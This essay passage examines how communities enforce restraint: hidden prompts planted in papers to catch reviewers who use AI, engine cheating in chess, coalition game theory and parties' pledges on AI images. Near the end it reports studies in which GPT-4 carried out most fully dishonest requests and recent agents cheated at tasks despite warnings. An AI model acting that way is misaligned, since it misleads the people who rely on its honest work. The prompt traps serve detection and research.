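In the earlier *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews from four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. They compared the reviews' overall wording with known human and machine text instead of classifying individual reviews. A profession can use this kind of estimate to learn how common a practice is without accusing anybody. The estimate is a share of text, while Pangram's figure is a share of reviews, so comparing the two doesn't show how fast the practice grew.

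### Rules that are easier to check

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a rule that lets reviewers polish their reviews with AI but bans every other use. A complete ban is easier to enforce, because detectors rarely mistake unaided human writing for AI writing. Detectors would miss some polished reviews, but those are the least serious violations.

When ICML's chairs designed Policy B, they noted that allowing polishing would prevent them from using certain detection tools, and that they would have to trust reviewers on several points. The 506 violators all came from Policy A. Nobody knows how many reviewers under Policy B asked a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, so the figures are no evidence that reviewers complied better with the permissive policy.

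Nihar Shah, who co-wrote both the study of detectors and the research on hidden marks, also helped to enforce the ban as ICML's scientific integrity chair. Independent tests of the marks would therefore be useful, though his involvement doesn't make the error rates wrong.

### NeurIPS and the objection from trust

NeurIPS, a third large AI conference, also put hidden instructions in its papers in 2026. It let reviewers use chatbots for background research, but its handbook barred them from sharing submissions with any model the conference had not approved.

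Several reviewers objected when they noticed the instructions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who said that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship reviewing depends on. Auer had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions to manipulate reviews. When reviewers asked, NeurIPS told them not to penalise the papers, but unreported suspicions may have hurt some authors.

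Shah replied that ICML's use of the method had received "overwhelming support", because people were tired of reviewers who pasted in machine-written text without effort. He led that project, so he is not a neutral judge of its popularity. Both reactions make sense if reviewers are conditional cooperators. They learn from visible enforcement that their colleagues care about the rule, but they also learn from the number of people caught how often others break it.

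NeurIPS went further with authors in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It required them to write their papers substantially themselves, and required reviewers to commit to not using AI to write reviews. According to Saha and colleagues, the organisers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, because Pangram had flagged a large share of their text.

A detector is safer to use on a long paper than on a single short review because it has many passages to judge. If it had a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each polished passage, and its errors were independent, it would almost never flag more than half of a paper. But it could repeatedly flag an author whose natural style resembles a model's. The organisers also used authors' declarations and submission patterns as evidence.

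ICLR still relies on disclosure and has made the rules stricter for authors. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires each paper to include a section explaining how the authors used AI.

### Chess with engines banned

Chess organisations have dealt with the same problem for much longer. A chess engine is a program that calculates good moves, and an ordinary phone can now run one stronger than the world champion. A single hint from an engine at the right moment can decide a close game.

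FIDE, the international chess federation, bans engines in games over the board. It also bans players from having unapproved electronic devices in the playing venue, and if an arbiter finds one on a player, he loses the game. Because arbiters can't see where a player got an idea, the rule lets them penalize something they can search for, without proving that he used an engine. Like ICML's complete ban, it forbids some harmless behaviour to make violations easier to prove.

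Proven cases at the top level are rare, and the penalties are severe:

| Player | Tournament | FIDE's penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sébastien Feller | Chess Olympiad, 2010 | Suspension of two years and nine months |
| Gaioz Nigalidze | Dubai Open, 2015 | Three-year ban and loss of grandmaster title |
| Igors Rausis | Strasbourg, 2019 | Six-year ban and loss of grandmaster title |

A ban of several years can end a professional player's career, so FIDE can deter most players even if it catches few cheaters. Players with little left to win from chess are harder to deter, as are members of any profession who are about to retire.

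Online chess sites can't physically search players, so they compare each player's moves with an engine's choices and look for play that is too accurate for the player's strength. One game is weak evidence because good players often find the best move, but someone who cheats regularly leaves a record of hundreds of games. Chess.com, the largest site, said in 2020 that it was closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating and had closed nearly half a million in all.

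Like ICML's 1%, these totals count only the cheats who were caught. The penalty is light for an anonymous amateur, who loses little besides a username, but it matters much more to a known grandmaster. Even so, Chess.com long handled such cases privately and let some titled players return after they confessed. This gave offenders a reason to confess, but it also kept other players from seeing how the site enforced its rule.

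The dispute over the American grandmaster Hans Niemann drew public attention to this system. In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, withdrew from a tournament after losing to him. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger but denied cheating over the board. Chess.com then reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games but that it had found no concrete evidence of cheating over the board. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason.

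Suspicion can do damage even when nobody proves a violation. Players who think their opponents might be cheating may play worse or refuse to play, and honest players who are suspected have no easy way to clear themselves.

### Chess with engines allowed

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and a game can last more than a year. They play from home and have always been free to consult books and, later, databases of past games. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) also permits engines.

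A ban on engines in correspondence chess would be very hard to police. No arbiter can watch a player at home for a year, and accurate moves are weaker evidence of cheating when the player has had several days to find each one. If the probability of detection, q, is close to zero, no realistic penalty F makes the expected penalty, qF, larger than the gain from cheating, g. Players who obeyed the ban would then lose to those who secretly broke it, an example of Hardin's selection against conscience. Allowing everyone to use an engine removes this disadvantage for honest players.

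The downside of engine use in correspondence chess has been a huge increase in draws. Hans Berliner won 12 of his 16 games and drew the other four in the world correspondence championship that ended in 1968. Players with strong engines seldom make a losing mistake, and almost all games in recent championship finals have been draws. A final with 17 players has 136 games, since each pair meets once. If 95% are drawn, about seven games decide the title.

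Allowing engines was only part of the cause. Engines also became much stronger, and many players would probably have used them anyway under a ban that nobody could enforce. Allowing them made the contest fairer but couldn't preserve what it had measured. Players now compete mainly on how well they choose openings and direct their engines' analysis, and the differences between players are small.

Over-the-board chess could not change in this way without losing its point, because spectators and sponsors want to see what people can do unaided. FIDE also has a realistic chance of enforcing its ban, since the players sit in one room for a few hours. Correspondence players had neither reason to keep a ban. Those who dislike engines can still play slow games elsewhere, such as on Chess.com, which forbids engines even when players have days for each move.

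Reviewers, like correspondence chess players, work alone at home for weeks. But authors have more at stake in a reviewer's methods than spectators have in a correspondence game, and about half of the authors in ICML's survey wanted reviewers not to use models at all. Allowing models also risks a problem like the draws in correspondence chess, because if reviewers rely on the same few models, their reviews may become too similar to separate good papers from mediocre ones.

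Conferences can test whether reviewers who use AI are as good at telling strong papers from weak ones as those who don't. ICML reserved the right to randomly assign some willing reviewers to its two policies on AI use and compare their scores. NeurIPS set up an experiment for 2026 in which reviewers judge some papers unaided, some with free use of a model inside the reviewing system, and some with a model and more structured guidance. If the aided reviews are as good at separating strong papers from weak ones, there will be less reason to catch and punish reviewers who use models.

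## What can be done about those who openly reject the rules

ICML's hidden instructions caught reviewers who had promised not to use models but secretly did. Detection doesn't help against someone who never made the promise and openly breaks the rule. A community has to decide whether it can tolerate such people and, if it can't, how to change their incentives or their minds.

### How many rejecters a profession can tolerate

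Suppose that t members of the profession of 100 openly refuse to hold back. The others agree to put up with them, but will all stop holding back for good if anyone else defects. Each of the 100 − t members who hold back gets 7 − 0.1t a round. If one of them defects, he gets 9.9 − 0.1t once and nothing afterwards. Holding back is at least as good for him if

(7 − 0.1t)/(1 − δ) ≥ 9.9 − 0.1t, which means δ ≥ 2.9/(9.9 − 0.1t).

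The last column of the table gives the lowest chance of detection that deters a hidden violator when δ is 0.9.

| Open rejecters t | Payoff to each who holds back | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Lowest chance of detection at δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 0.29 | 5% |
| 30 | 4 | 0.42 | 8% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.59 | 16% |
| 60 | 1 | 0.74 | 32% |
| 69 | 0.1 | 0.97 | No chance is enough |
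| 70 | 0 | Impossible | – |

Restraint can survive even if half the profession rejects it, as long as the rest are fairly patient. It fails if 70 of 100 members reject it, because the remaining 30 get no net benefit from their agreement and so have nothing to lose if it collapses.

Well before that point, rejecters make hidden violators harder to deter. A hidden violator risks losing the benefits of other people's restraint, and those benefits are smaller when there are 50 rejecters. At δ = 0.9, the community then has to catch hidden violators more than three times as often to deter them as it would with no rejecters.

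The calculation assumes that members don't mind rejecters doing better than they do (with 50 rejecters, each rejecter gets 5 and each restrainer gets 2). It also assumes that nobody can switch sides without triggering the collapse. If members could avoid punishment by announcing that they now reject the rule, every would-be cheat would do so. A community that tolerates rejecters therefore needs a list of who has agreed to what, and has to treat leaving the list as a defection.

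### Stable coalitions

So far we have assumed that the number of rejecters is fixed. But if people lose nothing by refusing, those who have no objection to the rule may refuse too, and benefit from the restraint of others.

D'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and Weymark (1983) studied this problem in cartels, where a firm may prefer to stay outside and benefit from the high prices members maintain. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applied the same stability test to treaties. The same reasoning applies to the profession of 100 if each person decides once whether to join a group, and the group holds back only if doing so benefits its members.

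As before, 31 is the smallest group that gains by holding back, and each of its members gets 0.1. If one of them leaves, the other 30 stop holding back and he gets nothing, so he stays. An outsider gets 3.1 and would get only 0.2 by joining, so he stays out. In a group of 32, any member could leave and get 3.1 instead of 0.2, because the remaining 31 would keep holding back. The stable coalition therefore has 31 members, with 69 people outside it.

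The same group of 31 was unstable in the original version of the game because the other 30 kept holding back after a member left. In this version, each member stays because the others' restraint depends on him.

This coalition doesn't achieve much. Each person who holds back adds 7 to the profession's total payoff, so the coalition's 31 members add 217, whereas restraint by all 100 people would add 700. It is also unclear who would volunteer, since everyone would rather be one of the 69 who don't hold back.

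Barrett's more discouraging result was that large coalitions tend to be stable only when cooperation has little to offer. Changing the cost of holding back in the example gives the same pattern:

| Cost of holding back | Stable coalition | Payoff to each if all 100 hold back | Share of the possible gain achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9.5 | 6% |
| 3 | 31 | 7 | 31% |
| 9 | 91 | 1 | 91% |

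When people give up little by restraining themselves, a handful of them gain by doing so even if no one else joins them, and everyone else can safely leave it to them. The group needs nearly everyone to take part if restraint requires a large sacrifice, but even universal restraint then leaves each person only slightly better off.

### Changing what it costs to stay outside

The coalition stays small because outsiders get the same benefits as members without holding back themselves. If the group could keep some of the benefits to itself, more people would join. This works better when the coalition is nearly complete than when it is starting. With 99 members holding back, the last outsider gets 9.9 and would get 7 by joining, so withholding about 30% of the outsider's benefits is enough to bring them in. With only 31 holding back, the group would have to withhold 94% to attract a 32nd member.

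Excluding people who reject the rules also requires a benefit that the group can withhold. Fishermen who restore a lake can keep others from fishing there. But scientists who refrain from releasing a dangerous microbe protect everyone, so they cannot withhold that protection from colleagues who refuse to follow the rule.

The group can instead penalize outsiders in some unrelated way. Nordhaus (2015) proposed this for climate policy in *Climate Clubs*. Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, the only stable coalitions without tariffs did very little to cut emissions. With a target price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of about 2% was enough for every region to join. At $100 per ton, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside, because complying cost them more than the tariff did.

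In the profession of 100, any penalty above 2.9 makes joining worthwhile, whatever the size of the group that imposes it. Someone who rejects the rule doesn't have to accept the reasons for it, or even believe the danger is real, to see that refusing would leave them worse off than joining.

Unlike most punishments, a moderate tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, so club members don't face the problem of Axelrod's agents, who lost points whenever they punished somebody. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate, and a large country or bloc might. The penalty also depends on outsiders wanting to trade with the club, just as the sanctions in Ostrom's villages depended on people wanting to remain members.

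Members can sometimes pay outsiders to join, too. When 31 people hold back, a 32nd who joins adds 0.1 to each of their payoffs, or 3.1 altogether, and loses 2.9 himself. The 31 could therefore compensate him and come out slightly ahead. But he would then get about 3.1, while those who joined for free would still get little more than 0.1 and would wish they had refused and waited for an offer.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to help developing countries comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Since the treaty used both trade penalties and payments, its success doesn't show which mattered more.

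### Experiments on joining an institution

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 participants played a public goods game for 30 rounds. Before each round, each participant chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group whose members couldn't.

At first only about 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions. Its members contributed more from the start, and some paid to punish free riders. In the other group, contributions fell almost to zero. By the last round, about 93% of participants were in the group with sanctions and contributed nearly everything they had. Many of those who moved had been free riders, and began contributing as soon as they arrived.

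This is encouraging evidence that people who avoid an institution because they expect it to be unpleasant can change their minds, without being forced, when they see its members doing better. But each group in the experiment had its own common project, so people who stayed out of the group with sanctions got nothing from its contributions. In the profession of 100, by contrast, an outsider sees members doing worse than he is, so he has no reason to join.

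Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied this harder case in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. People in a small group first said whether they were willing to join an institution that would force its members to contribute in full. Those who were willing then voted on whether to set it up, which required unanimity. Anyone who stayed out could contribute nothing and still share in the benefits.

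With the payoffs of the earlier Zurich experiments, three full contributors in a group of four each do better than if nobody contributed, so selfish people should vote for an institution of three. But the fourth person, who contributes nothing, ends up with nearly twice as much as each contributor.

Participants formed institutions, which increased cooperation. But they often voted against an institution that would leave somebody out, even when they would have gained from it. Most of the institutions they set up included everybody.

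The theory of stable coalitions may therefore be too optimistic about small groups. A coalition of 31 would leave its members barely better off and outsiders much better off, and many people might prefer no coalition at all.

Voting no could also be a sensible tactic, because it shows the holdout that he can't free ride. If the profession of 100 agrees that nobody will hold back unless everybody joins, each member gets 7 by joining and 0 by refusing, so anyone who cares only about his payoff will join. But one person who rejects the rule on principle can then stop the whole scheme. A holdout may also doubt the threat, because the other 99 would each get 6.9 by going ahead without him. A lower threshold is safer. An agreement that takes effect at 80 members can survive 20 refusals, though some people will then refuse in the hope that 80 others will join.

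### Disputes over application and validity

People who openly reject a rule also affect restraint through their arguments. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2020) separates disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. A reviewer who asks whether a grammar checker counts as a language model is disputing how ICML's ban applies, while one who says reviewers should be free to use any tool is disputing its validity.

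Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, who study international politics, argue that disputes about how a norm applies are normal and can strengthen it. People who argue over a norm's scope usually accept that it binds them, and the argument can produce a clearer rule. Widespread disputes about whether the norm is valid at all tend to weaken it.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann compare the histories of international norms. They judge a norm's strength by whether governments endorse it, comply with it and write it into their own rules, and by how others react when someone breaks it. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials defended brutal interrogations largely by arguing that the methods were not torture, or that certain protections did not cover the prisoners. They did not claim that torture was acceptable, and the ban kept broad support. Opponents of the ban on commercial whaling, by contrast,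 argued that there is nothing wrong with hunting whales whose numbers can sustain it. Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993 despite the ban, and Japan did the same after leaving the International Whaling Commission in 2019. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider the whaling ban weakened.

Bicchieri's account of norms suggests that an official who denies torturing anyone leaves intact the belief that people shouldn't torture, while one who defends torture attacks that belief directly.

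The comparison can't establish cause, because governments may dare to challenge a norm's validity only once it is already weak. The two kinds of dispute can also be hard to tell apart, since someone who finds an exception for everything he wants to do has rejected the norm in practice. Still, the distinction gives a community a reason to offer critics a regular way to change the rule. A critic who expects the rule to be reviewed may argue about its terms, as the biologists did at Asilomar, instead of telling everyone to ignore it.

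### Parties' pledges on AI images

Political parties can now produce realistic pictures of almost anything in seconds. A party that gives up deceptive or unlabelled images may lose ground to one that doesn't, and voters may come to distrust every party's pictures. Many European parties promised restraint in 2024, and most of Germany's main parties did so before the February 2025 federal election.

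#### The European Parliament election of 2024

International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, drew up a code of conduct with the European Commission and the European parties. Signatories promised not to use deceptive images of candidates or officials, and to use AI-generated content only if they labelled it clearly. They also promised to remove any of their own content that broke the code. The code was voluntary and set no penalties.

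International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) lists ten European parties and seven national ones as signatories. One of the European parties is Identity and Democracy (ID), an alliance of far-right parties. News reports from the time of the signing on 9 April differ on whether ID intended to join. ANSA (2024) reported that ID had announced it would not adhere to the code, while Lory (2024), in *New code of conduct aims to ensure 'transparent and fair' EU elections*, wrote that ID had not signed but wanted to join. ID probably signed after the ceremony.

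The best evidence that a signatory broke the code also concerns ID. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) identified dozens of cases in which ID had used AI images, and found a label on only one. Many of the images showed migrants "invading" Europe. DFRLab went too far in concluding that nearly all these posts violated the code, because ID had been posting such images since autumn 2023, before it signed. Even the three posters that DFRLab presents as breaches may predate the signing on 9 April, because they urged members of the Parliament not to support a migration pact that the Parliament voted on the next day. ID's clearest failure was leaving unlabelled images online after it had promised to remove content that broke the code.

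ID's member parties also used AI images. Alliance4Europe's *Salvini and Lega’s electoral campaign uses non-watermarked AI images* counted 19 posts by the Italian party Lega and its leader, Matteo Salvini, that appeared to contain unmarked AI images. One of Salvini's posts, showing a pregnant man, had 612,000 views. France's Rassemblement National put at least three AI images on a campaign website. But the code bound only those national parties that signed it themselves, and neither of these had. An alliance could therefore sign the code while its member parties, which did most of the campaigning, were free to ignore it.

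The code included no way to punish ID, and DFRLab said only that any consequences remained to be seen. That October, ANSA reported on a study which concluded that voluntary agreements had not prevented parties from sharing political deepfakes. DFRLab investigated only the far right, so its findings don't show how well the other nine European parties followed the code.

The rule does not seem to have caught on in France since. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) found that parties left most of their AI-generated content unlabelled in the 2026 municipal elections and used such content more routinely than before.

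#### The German election of 2025

The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024) reports that the SPD, CDU, CSU, Greens, FDP and Left made the German pledge on 22 December 2024. The BSW, a left-wing populist party, refused to sign. The far-right AfD was not involved.

The AfD could hardly have joined, because the agreement ruled out any cooperation with it. In the SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024), the signatories promised to unmistakably label every AI-generated image, video or recording and not to use deepfakes to put words in their rivals' mouths. A party that thought another had broken the agreement was supposed to raise it through the parties' managements, and had no other remedy.

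The AfD already used many AI images before the agreement and seldom labelled them. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) collected 883 posts with AI-generated content from party-linked accounts in that period and found labels on 4%.

*Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI* (Kruschinski and Votta, 2026) examined nearly 69,000 Facebook and Instagram posts from the last four weeks of the campaign. A detector flagged possible AI images, and trained coders checked them. The AfD used AI images in 7.0% of its posts, and 4.0% of those posts carried a label. The other major parties used them in 0.4% of their posts, and 36.7% of those carried a label.

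This second group includes two parties that had not signed, the BSW and Freie Wähler, but they account for only 10 of its 267 AI posts. Depending on how many of those ten were labelled, the six signatories labelled between 34% and 38% of their AI posts, so they broke their promise in more than 60% of the cases the researchers found. The true rate of violations is probably higher, because the count of labelled posts includes labels added by Facebook or Instagram, and the parties had promised to add their own.

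Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025), in *A new face of political advertising?*, found even worse compliance among the Instagram accounts of the major parties and their youth organisations. None of the 68 images they classified as AI-generated had a label. The AfD had posted 39 of them, but eight came from the CSU, which had signed the agreement, and 13 from the SPD's youth wing, which the agreement may not have covered. The sample is small, and coders identified the images by eye, so a few may have been misclassified.

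Kruschinski and Votta think the agreement helps explain why the mainstream parties labelled more of their images than the AfD did, but acknowledge that their study can't show cause and effect. Parties that care about transparency may be more willing both to sign a pledge and to use labels. Without figures on how often the six parties labelled AI images before December 2024, nobody can tell whether signing changed what they did. Neither study measured whether parties kept the promise about deepfakes.

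The other parties did not copy the AfD, at least in this campaign. An AfD post was more than 20 times as likely as a signatory's to contain an unlabelled AI image. The signatories had some reason to use AI images, since posts with them drew about 34% more reactions, comments and shares than other posts, after allowing for several differences between parties and platforms. But they had promised only to label such images, so they may have used few of them for reasons that had little to do with the agreement, such as fear of embarrassment.

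Parties that refuse to sign the pledge don't necessarily do what it forbids. The BSW refused, but Kruschinski and Votta found only one AI image in its 692 posts, while the CSU and other signatories were posting AI images without labels.

Neither pledge gave a determined outsider a reason to change. Anyone could sign the European code without giving anything up, so ID could join without altering its campaign. The German parties excluded the AfD from their agreement, but the AfD lost nothing it valued. Its voters might have punished it if they had cared about unlabelled images, but its rivals had no other way to put pressure on it. The six signatories did have some influence over one another, and could have checked each other's posts and complained in public.

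A law can bind parties that sign no voluntary agreement. Kruschinski and Votta note that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes labelling a legal duty, which applies to the AfD as much as to the SPD. Enforcement still depends on finding the unlabelled images, and the detector they used missed about 18% of AI images in a test, even at its more sensitive setting. Their research also led to a public website that shows the AI images they detected, so journalists and voters can see which parties use them.

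## How AI changes the gain from defecting and the cost of enforcement

A penalty deters a hidden violator when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds his gain, or qF > g. Guilt can deter him too. If breaking a rule costs someone m in self-respect, he does better to keep it when

qF + m > g.

AI can increase the gain from defecting, g, by making forbidden work faster, and reduce the moral cost, m, by letting people leave the cheating to a machine. It can raise or lower the chance of detection, q, because models can help people cheat but can also help their colleagues check on them.

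### What researchers gain by using models

Scientists who write papers with a language model usually break no rule, but their extra output suggests how much a colleague gives up by refusing to use one. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this extra output in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from three repositories, dated January 2018 to June 2024.

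To find authors who used AI, the researchers compared abstracts from before 2023 with GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, then flagged later abstracts whose wording resembled the rewrites. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of the author's first flagged abstract. After adoption, adopters posted more papers than similar non-adopters: 36% more in the repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in the one for biology, and 60% more in the one for social science.

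The gains were largest for researchers who probably found writing in English hardest. They ranged from 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some members of a profession would therefore lose more than others from a ban on models.

#### A dispute over the size of the gain

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that this method finds a gain even if there is none. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, an author who posts n papers in a month has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of being counted as an "adopter" that month. The month before adoption must contain no flagged papers, so the author probably posted fewer papers than usual, and the study used that month as the baseline for later output.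 If p is 30% and authors post papers at random times, output in the month before adoption averages 30% below normal, so a return to normal looks like a 43% rise.

Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis for the first repository, then replaced the detector with rules that carry no information about AI use, and also ran it on years before ChatGPT existed. Converted to percentages, their results were:

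| What counted as adopting a model | Apparent rise in output |
| --- | --- |
| The detector flagged an abstract | 43% |
| An abstract contained "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| A random draw flagged an abstract | 35% |
| The detector flagged an abstract before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, the original team (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the problem is real but too small to explain everything. They assigned flags at random, at the same rate as the detector, and found that adopters' estimated output was still about 13% higher with the detector's flags than with the random ones. They also looked at authors the detector had flagged in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. It rose by 17%, or 25% with a stricter detector, while the same comparison before ChatGPT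 found no rise. But this test had no control group, so general growth in preprints may account for some of the increase. A more cautious test, which included future adopters among the controls, gave an estimate of 7%.

Even Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that models caused any of these increases, because ambitious researchers may be quicker to adopt models. Users probably produce more, but by well under the original 36%.

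Hardin's argument that selection removes people who hold back depends heavily on the size of the gain from defecting. In the earlier example of students who copy their supervisors, suppose students get jobs in proportion to their supervisor's output. After ten academic generations, refusers fall from half the field to 34% if model users produce 7% more, to 17% if they produce 17% more, and to 4% if they produce 36% more.

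Preprints also overstate what authors gain, because a paper helps a career less if no journal accepts it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and official records, describes an automated system that wrote 166 complete papers. Reviewers scored 140 of them on a scale like ICLR's, and the average score was 3.17. Only 11.4% of the papers averaged six.

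Part of the gain also comes at other people's expense. The number of permanent jobs doesn't grow when everyone writes more papers, so if all researchers adopt models, they may end up ranked as they were before, with more papers to review. Wang and colleagues report that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and that much of the increase came from manuscripts that a detector linked to heavy AI use. At ICLR, annual growth in submissions went from 25% to 59%. Neither figure proves that models were the cause, and growing interest in AI could also explain the rise at ICLR, which is an AI conference.

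#### Polished writing as a sign of quality

Models may also make careless work harder to spot. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each paper's writing by the length of its words and sentences. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if they were written without a model, but less likely if they were written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal.

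An editor who knew which papers were written with a model's help could still learn something from a paper's complexity, because it is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. If the editor doesn't know, the two patterns partly cancel out and he has to judge the research itself, which takes longer.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined changes in papers' vocabulary, range of topics and structure, and concluded that LLMs' systemic impact on research "remains limited". This is compatible with higher output, since researchers may be writing more papers of much the same kind.

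### Leaving the cheating to a machine

People sometimes refrain from cheating because they don't want to think of themselves as cheats. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this reluctance weakens when a machine does the cheating. In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60.

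Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest gave instructions to a simple program, which did the reporting for them.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls himself | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose honest or dishonest examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

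In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

The differences are consistent with people finding it morally uncomfortable to cheat. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to write that a one should be reported as a six, while the dial let them ask for profit and leave the method to the program.

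The 15% looks worse than it is because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But random choices don't explain the whole effect. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, far more than chance would produce. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

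#### Human and machine accomplices

How people give instructions seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives them. When 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words for both a person and a language model, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked the model no more often than the person. In a second game, participants earned income and reported it for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They told machines to declare slightly less of it (82.9%) than they told people to declare (85.0%).

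In the die-roll game, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests. Human agents carried out 42%, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. In the tax game, GPT-4 carried out 61% and human agents 26%.

This matters for violations that need help. A scientist who wants to invent data may need an assistant to go along with it. Suppose a fraud requires three helpers who decide independently. At the die-roll rates, all three would comply 7% of the time if they were people and 80% if they were machines. A person who refuses may also report the request. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which would raise the chance of detection.

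The researchers also tested warnings on four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. In the three newer models, a general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective than the ban. However, a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add the ban.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of nine more recent agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps), found the same weakness. Telling an agent "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. The wording of the goal mattered here too, with agents cheating much less at chess when told to demonstrate their ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs.

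#### When delegation helps

An earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. One likely reason is that people who fix their instructions in advance can't later stop contributing out of anger at a free rider. Failing to contribute in that game can also hurt the person who does it, whereas cheating on a die roll does the cheat no harm. Delegation therefore seems most dangerous for rules that depend mainly on conscience.

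The rule against reviewing with a model is partly such a rule, because a reviewer can type "review this paper" without asking for an invented opinion on something he hasn't read. But he has colleagues, a reputation and perhaps a submission to lose, while the participants in these experiments were anonymous and playing for cents. The honesty rates are therefore weaker as a forecast of how many scientists will cheat than as evidence that vague instructions make cheating easier.

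### Who checks the machine's work

Someone who gives a task to a model must decide how carefully to check the result. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five strategies. The strictest is to accept a conclusion only after working through the reasoning oneself, and the loosest is to accept whatever the model produces unless an error is obvious. In between, the user can develop the work jointly with the model, audit its output before using it, or save the effort for tasks where a mistake would be serious.

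Users adjust their strategy according to how much they trust the model, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Hila argues that people who mainly want to produce a lot will drift towards accepting everything the model gives them. Because a model's answers are fluent whether or not they are right, these users may take a long time to discover the mistakes.

Hila describes two games that arise when many people use AI. The choice between checking the AI's output and simply delegating is a prisoner's dilemma, because a user who skips the checking saves effort while everyone shares the benefits of reliable work. The choice of whether to disclose AI use and show where information came from is closer to an assurance game, at least in a small group. Members do best if they all disclose, but a member whose colleagues disclose nothing does better to keep quiet too.

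A community could then end up in one of three situations:

- Nearly everyone delegates without checking, which Hila calls delegation lock-in.
- A lasting minority goes on checking while others delegate.
- Institutions require disclosure and audits, and careful use becomes normal.

#### How a bad norm locks in

Hila writes the payoff from delegating to AI when n people do it as P(n)/C + rn, where P is the quality of the work, C is the effort it takes, and r is the gain from working the same way as each additional colleague. r can be large when colleagues share tools and expect the same pace. Delegation lowers C, but beyond some level of use P falls, because errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them.

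Hila gives no figures. Suppose that in the profession of 100, P(n)/C is 8 − 0.04n. Suppose also that a member who checks gets 5 for his work, plus r for each member who checks. The payoff to each member is then:

| r | Everyone checks | Delegates alone | Everyone delegates | Checks alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 7 | 7.98 | 6 | 5.02 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 8.01 | 9 | 5.05 |

In the first row, the members are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 0.98 by delegating, whatever the others do, so they all delegate and end up with 6 instead of 7. A penalty above 0.98 would prevent this if detection were certain.

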